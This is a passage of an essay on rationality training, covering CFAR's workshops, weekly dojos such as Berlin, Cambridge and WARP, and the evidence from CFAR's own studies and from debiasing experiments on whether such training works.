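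In the announcement of the 2012 minicamps, Salamon wrote that three days, or even a week, isn't long enough to learn rationality, though it is long enough to "learn how to learn" it. According to the Australian participant, one instructor in 2026 had little hope of taking people from no skills to all 19, but did hope to find people who had 17 and teach them the other two. That is a reasonable aim for a short course, but it means that most of the training must happen somewhere else.

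CFAR also aimed to recruit people to work on AI risk, and it could do that without making its graduates reason any better. Salamon writes that most of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because it recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help with that risk in other ways. She admits that she paid most attention to guests who might do AI safety work, give money or spread the culture, and was too tired to care much about people with unfamiliar skills.

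### Dojos

*Rationality Dojo Examples?* comes from a reader who had expected to join a dojo and grow steadily more formidable. Several years later, the reader enjoyed the company of a local group but wrote, "I still feel as though my training has not yet begun." Commenters pointed to the summer camps. One imagined ranks with objective standards, and local instructors who would travel to seminars to keep up their skills, as martial arts teachers do.

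Weekly groups did appear. CFAR ran a dojo where Smith, who was in charge of its curriculum, presented new techniques each week. A group in Berlin met on Mondays, and its members shared the preparation. They meditated for ten minutes, reported on the previous week's commitments, and did two rounds of a CFAR exercise called resolve cycles, in which people try to solve a problem before a short timer runs out. They then held three 25-minute sessions on techniques, one person's problem or something like flashcard software, and ended by setting commitments for the next week. Members joined by invitation and had to take turns hosting.

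The commitments gave the Berlin group a regular test, though it mainly measured whether people had done what they said they would. Other groups struggled to establish a routine. When a dojo in Kansas City met in November 2019, only the organizer and two others came. One was a stranger who had found the group online and needed the format explained.

A meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 7 February 2026 was closer to karate practice. The organizers of this *Rationalist Practice Dojo*, Skyler and Evan, usually built an evening around one exercise, but this time they planned to repeat five of them quickly:

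- In calibration trivia, players answer factual questions and write down how confident they are.
- In cambist booking, they price things they value in a loop and try not to contradict themselves. Someone who values an hour at $20, a massage at two hours and the same massage at $70 has slipped, because two hours should be worth $40.
- In brainstorming, they keep producing solutions until they have really run out.
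- In evidentials, they state facts and say how they know each one, separating what they saw from what someone told them.
- In Bayes problems, they update odds at speed. If 1 percent of the women screened have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80 percent of those who have it and 10 percent of those who don't, a positive result turns odds of 1:99 into 8:99, or about 7.5 percent.

The trivia, pricing and Bayes exercises have answers that someone else can check, so a teacher can correct a bad estimate much as a karate teacher corrects a fist. They are also the exercises furthest from ordinary life, where someone choosing a career, for example, isn't given the base rate and the error rate.

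The most ambitious recent attempt came from WARP, the Wandering Applied Rationality Program, which draws on the staff of SPARC and ESPR, two summer camps that began under CFAR. Its director turned the 2025 program into a ten-day dojo and explained the design in *Principles and Generators of a Rationality Dojo*. The director thinks people leave most camps and workshops unable to remember most of the techniques, because an hour is too short to learn one properly. WARP therefore spent up to two days on each of four broad habits, such as "deep empiricism", which means testing beliefs yourself.

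Students practice each habit through "atomic motions", actions as basic as a single punch or block. The motion for deep empiricism is paraphrasing. A student recalls what a speaker said, puts it in their own words, and asks the speaker whether that was right. The director called on people at random throughout the day and made clear that nobody expected them to remember everything. Paraphrasing is a clever choice because a teacher usually can't see a student's reasoning, but everyone can hear a wrong paraphrase, and correcting it takes seconds. It tests only whether the student understood the speaker, who may be mistaken. To test beliefs about the world, the director relies on betting, where a loss is hard to explain away.

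WARP's director opened each morning with nine principles, including that there are no masters in the dojo and no single perfect form. In 2009, Yudkowsky had imagined the opposite, with superstars and a standardized program built from the best proven methods. The director's view is sensible while nobody knows which methods are best, and it protects students from teachers who claim too much. But a school without masters or a correct form has no standard for awarding a black belt, and it will struggle to show that it teaches better than other schools.

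Most of these groups had some drills and plenty of practice partners. Opponents were rare outside betting, and nobody seems to have taken up the idea of ranks. The nearest thing to a tournament was the Rationalist House Games of 2017, which CFAR apparently ran, according to Rice's timeline, but these were competitions between shared houses rather than between teaching methods. Rationality schools never started the regular contests that Yudkowsky credited with improving the martial arts. One commenter on *Rationality Dojos* thought the comparison with martial arts was wrong, and that rationality is more like hygiene or nutrition, which people practice all the time, mostly to avoid bad habits. That would justify the lack of tournaments but not the lack of measurement, since doctors can measure the effects of hygiene by counting infections.

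### CFAR's pause and return

CFAR stopped its workshops when the pandemic came in 2020. It was already under strain because a large funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, had made a final "exit grant" that February. Salamon also lost confidence in her work. She came to think she had put much of her effort into getting people to adopt a shared story, when she should have been more open to what they saw for themselves.

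She announced the workshops' return five years later, in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025). CFAR held pilot workshops in California in November 2025 and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and charged $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income. About two thirds of the material was classic, including TAPs. The rest encouraged people to respect the parts of themselves that a technique might override. All the instructors were now part-time, partly so that none would depend on CFAR for their income or sense of purpose. Salamon also asked people to say "A Center for Applied Rationality", so that CFAR wouldn't seem to claim to be the only one. Readers objected that this sounded like nonsense in conversation, and she soon asked for it only where convenient.

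Duncan Sabien, who had worked at CFAR for three years, posted a warning under the announcement, saying he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending. He said he had seen certain staff members put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, that some of the same people were still involved, and that he didn't trust their assurances of reform. He thought more than 95 percent of participants had no such problem, and said he couldn't be more specific. Salamon denied that the staff had ever neglected their basic duties to participants. She admitted mistakes in how CFAR shaped its community's thinking, and acknowledged that she had harmed some people, mostly outside the standard workshops, by pressing on parts of their minds that couldn't take it. Another former colleague said he knew of no case in which staff had exploited a participant at the AI recruitment workshops where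 he worked. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without details, but both sides agree that spending several days rethinking your life among strangers leaves you vulnerable.

Another commenter asked why rationality training seemed to set off psychosis. Salamon knew of two full manic or psychotic episodes during or shortly after a workshop, among about 1,800 attendees, and one more in someone CFAR had accepted but who had not yet attended. These numbers are too small to show whether workshops raise the risk, and staff may not have heard of every case. CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to talk to a psychiatrist first.

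CFAR scheduled its next workshop for 30 September to 4 October 2026 in the San Francisco Bay Area, in the same format. By then much of the community's effort had moved from training individuals to running shared resources. The team behind LessWrong became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, according to the EA Forum, and WARP held its 2025 dojo at Lighthaven, Lightcone's venue in Berkeley. Salamon suggested that readers who mainly wanted to support a rationality movement could join a local meetup or donate to Lightcone instead of attending a workshop. In 2009 Hanson had preferred improving institutions to training individuals, but a forum and a conference venue still depend on how well their users think.

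## How anyone could tell whether the training works

In *A Sense That More Is Possible*, Yudkowsky sketches a trial that would give half the entrants version A of a three-month program and the other half version B, then survey them all five years later. He complains that the usual experiment on a bias has students practice for an hour and take a test two weeks later.

If the organizers compare two programs, rather than one program with no program, both groups get the same company, attention and excitement. If A's graduates then do better, the teaching is the likely reason. But if both groups do equally well, nobody can tell whether both programs worked or neither did. To find out, the organizers would need a third group, just as keen, who agree to go untrained for five years. They would also have to decide what to ask in the survey. LessWrong's wiki page *Rationality Verification* calls verification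 "possibly the single largest problem" for people who want to train rationality systematically.

### Three posts about testing

Yudkowsky's next three posts address the problem. The first, *Epistemic Viciousness*, discusses Gillian Russell's essay on the martial arts. When Russell was eleven, she believed a teacher who told her class that if they punched the air with enough devotion for three years, they could kill a bull with one blow. "Epistemic viciousness" is her term for having vices, such as gullibility, that make a person bad at acquiring true beliefs.

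Russell thinks martial artists suffer from "data poverty". Nobody outside a war can check how much force it takes to break a neck, and a teacher who can't test a technique can't test ways of improving it either. Students also treat the dojo as sacred. They can't learn the art from a book, so they have to trust the teacher, and someone who has practiced a special move for 20 years doesn't want to hear that it's useless. Her main complaint is that martial artists go on believing whatever they are told, as though it were safe to do so.

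This weakens Yudkowsky's comparison with the martial arts. He thought many schools had declined once people stopped fighting in earnest. He recalled a master whose students fell over when he attacked them with *ki*, a supposed life energy. A skeptic then fought the master and beat him badly.

Commenters pointed to mixed martial arts tournaments, which put fighters from different styles in the same ring. Some styles proved far better than others, and fighters quickly combined the best techniques. One commenter objected that the rules shut out styles designed to do maximum damage, but withdrew the claim when another asked how they would know if it were false. Others noted that tournament fighters face one unarmed opponent at a time, which is poor preparation for facing a knife or a gang. A rationality tournament would have the same limitation, since people would get better at whatever it scored.

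Winning a fight doesn't prove that the fighter's theories are right. In judo you either throw your opponent or you don't, yet Russell knew a senior judo student who insisted that strength was unimportant. Finding out which methods work therefore requires comparing methods as well as fighters.

In *Schools Proliferating Without Evidence*, published on 15 March, Yudkowsky uses psychotherapy as a warning. He cites a review of hundreds of studies of therapists by Robyn Dawes, one of the researchers he admired in "A Sense That More Is Possible". By this account, patients improved faster than people who did nothing, but every school of therapy did equally well, and therapists' experience made no difference. Patients who talked to a randomly chosen college professor for the same amount of time improved as much. With no test to show which schools worked better, a therapist gained prestige by founding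 a new one. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this evidence is old and that he has heard of better results for cognitive behavioral therapy. Still, if people who attend a rationality workshop do better than people who stay at home, the techniques may have little to do with it.

Later the same day, in *Three Levels of Rationality Verification*, he sorted tests by what they are good for:

- A *reputational* test shows that a teacher or school isn't a fraud. A martial arts master passes by fighting masters of other schools and not losing too often.
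- An *experimental* test shows which method is better. Researchers teach 100 students by method A and 100 by method B, assign them at random, and give them all the same measurement.
- An *organizational* test is hard enough to cheat on that an institution can use it to hire people or award degrees.

Asking people how happy they are from 1 to 10 works as an experimental test because averaging many answers shrinks the errors. If chance moves each person's score by one standard deviation, it moves the average of 100 people by only a tenth of a standard deviation. But if an employer paid staff to be happy, they would all soon answer 10. Calibration, the match between people's confidence and how often they are right, can also be gamed. A student who flips a coin for every true-or-false question and always claims 50 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything, so a dojo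 couldn't safely award a black belt on calibration alone.

### The trial of 2012

CFAR tried to test its early workshops experimentally in its first summer. It randomly admitted 15 applicants, kept 17 others as controls, and surveyed both groups beforehand and again about a year later. It also surveyed their friends. Staff tried scoring interviews for epistemic rationality too, but stopped because the scores were unreliable.

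In December 2013 CFAR reported that income, happiness and exercise hadn't visibly risen, and called this "non-negligible evidence of absence". Whether it was depends on the size of effect one had in mind. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations with the usual 5 percent test, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. With 16 in each group, d has to be about 1.0, which is enormous for a few days of classes. To detect d = 0.2, a trial needs about 390 people per group.

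If the true effect was 0.2, CFAR's trial had roughly a 9 percent chance of detecting it and a 91 percent chance of missing it. If the workshop did nothing, the chance of a null result was 95 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.91/0.95, or 0.96, so the null result should hardly change anyone's mind about a small benefit. For an effect of 1.0, the ratio is about 0.2/0.95, which cuts the odds of such an effect to about a fifth of what they were. The trial is good evidence that a workshop doesn't transform people's income or happiness within a year, but it provides almost no evidence about whether it helps a little.

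The trial did find gains in two other areas, general self-efficacy (seeing problems as solvable and oneself as able to solve them) and emotional stability, both with p-values below 0.01. Dan Keys (2015), who reported these results for CFAR in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, warned that a small trial with many outcomes tends to produce false positives and to exaggerate the effects it does find. In a simple comparison of two groups this small, a difference must be nearly a full standard deviation to reach p < 0.01, although adjusting for people's starting scores could lower that threshold. When Keys measured the same traits in a larger sample, he found gains of 0.16 and 0.13 standard deviations.

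CFAR was slow to publish the details. Around the end of 2014, a LessWrong commenter noticed that CFAR claimed on its website to be breaking new ground with randomized trials, and advised people not to donate until it published some. A CFAR representative admitted that the page was out of date and that they shouldn't be making the claim. A year later, a member of the 2012 control group complained that they still hadn't seen the results and said they trusted CFAR's new study less because of it. Keys explained that the staff hadn't posted the results because they thought so small a study wasn't very informative, but he agreed that this was a mistake. He was right, because readers can't judge an organization's successes if it publishes them more readily than its failures.

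According to Hoffman's *CFAR*, a blog post by a workshop attendee, the organization also ran randomized trials of some epistemic techniques online and published the results. Several of the ways it tried to teach epistemic rationality failed.

### A year after the workshop

Keys's own study is larger but has no control group. To create one, CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend a workshop and keep them away for a year. Instead, it surveyed 196 people about a week before workshops held between February 2014 and April 2015, and 135 of them answered again about a year later.

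| Measure | Change (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | yes |
| Satisfaction with work or school | 0.36 | yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | yes |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | yes |
| Income | 0.05 | no |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | no |

A change of 0.36 would move an average participant to about the 64th percentile of the original group. Participants also said they found a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 before. They were somewhat more satisfied with their love lives, apparently because the share in a relationship had risen from 58 to 67 percent. Many people in their twenties might enter a relationship over a year even without the training.

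The income result is more informative than the one from 2012 because it compares each person with their earlier self. Its margin of error runs from about −0.05 to 0.15. A 25 percent raise would be about 0.22 on the rough scale used earlier for Falkovich's argument. Keys's income scale is a little different, but his figures make an average raise of that size unlikely within the first year. They don't rule out a later one, and a year is a short time for a career to change.

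Keys learned very little about whether people reasoned better. He tested four errors, giving each question to half the participants before the workshop and the other half afterward so that nobody could practice. For three of them (overconfidence or underconfidence, anchoring on an irrelevant number, and being swayed by how a choice is presented), the group showed no significant bias before the workshop, so the study couldn't detect an improvement. He tested the fourth with a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say they can't tell because they don't know whether Anne is married. But if she is, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her, so the answer is yes. The share who got this right was 34 percent before the workshop and 43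 percent after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Keys devoted much of his report to reasons for doubt. Participants described themselves, and the workshop had taught them which answers sounded good. He therefore advised giving less weight to the gains in planning for obstacles and using emotions, which account for the two largest effects in the table. CFAR had also asked two friends of each participant to rate that participant, but was still collecting their answers.

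Nearly a third of participants never returned the second survey. If none of them had changed, the true effects would be 69 percent as large as reported, and the gain in work satisfaction would fall from 0.36 to 0.25. Keys thought this too pessimistic, because people who needed several reminders had improved almost as much as most of those who answered sooner. When he pressed participants from two workshops until 88 percent had replied, their average gain matched the whole sample's. These are good checks, and missing answers probably don't explain most of the improvement.

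People might also have improved without a workshop. Keys pointed out that conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year at this age, far less than 0.24. Some participants answered the second survey after six months and others after more than fifteen. If they had been improving steadily anyway, those who waited longer should have improved more, but they hadn't. Still, people who pay thousands of dollars for a workshop may be about to change their lives in other ways.

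His answer to the last problem, regression to the mean, is much weaker. Suppose people sign up when they feel stuck, with life satisfaction half a standard deviation below what is usual for people like them, and that scores taken a year apart have a correlation of 0.6. On average they will rise by

(1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2

without any help, slightly more than the 0.17 Keys found. He noted that many people signed up months ahead and so had time to recover before the first survey. He also asked five colleagues whether guests tended to arrive at a high or low point in their lives, on a scale from −10 to 10. They answered +3, −4, +3, −2 and +2, which is close to no opinion at all.

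A commenter suggested comparing participants with people who had wanted to come but couldn't because of their schedules. That would have dealt with much of this problem, but it wouldn't have separated the effects of the techniques from those of the friendships, the late-night conversations or the new self-image, all of which Keys deliberately counted as effects of the workshop. In a LessWrong comment, Keys said there was no definitive measure of rationality and probably wouldn't be one soon, so CFAR relied on a mix of indicators and used standard psychological scales mainly as a sanity check.

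### What larger experiments found

Psychologists have tested some narrower skills with better designs. Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, reported on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Some forecasters received less than an hour of training in probability and common biases, while a control group got none. Everyone then estimated the chances of world events. In its simplest form, the score is

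(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 70 percent for something that happens scores 0.09, and lower is better. The coin flipper who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time and gains nothing. Trained forecasters beat the control group by 6 to 11 percent.

This is the best evidence that short training can improve reasoning about real events, because people can't get a good score just by sounding persuasive. The gain is modest, near the low end of what Alexander had predicted for such training in some fields.

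Effects can also last longer than the two weeks Yudkowsky complained about. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge, Haewon Yoon, Irene Scopelliti and colleagues had people play a computer game or watch a video about biases such as anchoring and the tendency to look only for confirming evidence. The games reduced bias by at least 32 percent immediately and at least 24 percent two or more months later. The videos reduced it by about 19 percent both times. The games, which did better at least at first, included practice and personal feedback, as a dojo would. People also improved on types of problem that the training hadn't covered.

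It is harder to show that training transfers to a realistic decision. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), using a business case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Some of the 290 graduate students happened to be scheduled for training before the case and others after it, and nobody told them the two were connected. Those who had already trained were less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

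So people can learn to make certain errors less often, and some of the improvement carries over to new problems. That is evidence against the strongest form of Kahneman's pessimism. But none of these studies followed people for five years or looked at how their lives went, and a better forecasting score doesn't make someone visibly formidable.

### Why CFAR got less far than it hoped

Salamon's *Comment reply* (2022) offers an insider's explanation, which she labels "personal guesswork". She writes that CFAR's staff kept or dropped classes based on whether the staff found them convincing, whether students liked them and seemed changed by them, and whether the staff liked those changes. She thinks the staff paid too little attention to whether a class helped anyone make long-term progress on a problem outside the workshop.

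Salamon thinks the incentives made this hard to avoid. Checking a technique against real work is slow and the result may be unwelcome, while teaching a class that impresses people is immediately rewarding. She had hoped that students' own goals would provide the test, but with many goals, such as doing well in a career, people can feel they are making progress by getting better at persuading others or themselves. This happens less easily in mathematics, programming and woodworking.

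Concern about AI didn't give CFAR a way to test its techniques either. Nobody could tell for years whether a technique had made AI safer, but the staff could see right away whether it had moved someone toward a career in AI safety. At workshops CFAR ran between 2018 and 2020, partly to recruit for MIRI, Salamon avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks because she wanted to impress participants. She says programs that supported actual research sometimes gave better feedback, and a few techniques proved useful there.

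Salamon's account fits the studies, which mostly recorded how people felt about themselves and their work. It doesn't show that a better-run CFAR would have succeeded. The reader whose question prompted her post had also suggested that training may not be able to fix what holds people back. Salamon did not include this among the hypotheses she thought applied, but an organization with weak tests would have disappointed people whether or not a better art was possible.

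Her most detailed example is "internal double crux", in which one person takes both sides of a disagreement, usually between an explicit argument and a gut feeling. She modeled it partly on how mathematicians read a proof they accept but can't yet see the point of, going back and forth until the result seems obvious. She then put many people through a 90-minute exercise on whether AI risk was real. She gave the technique a prominent place in workshops largely because it often persuaded people to take the risk seriously.

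Salamon now suspects that the technique often helped people argue themselves out of feelings that were right. A man she calls Bob had burned out badly while working on AI safety. After a session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about it, and he went back to the work. If CFAR had surveyed him then, it would have recorded a success, but about a year later he burned out again. She has several similar stories, though no count of the people the technique helped.
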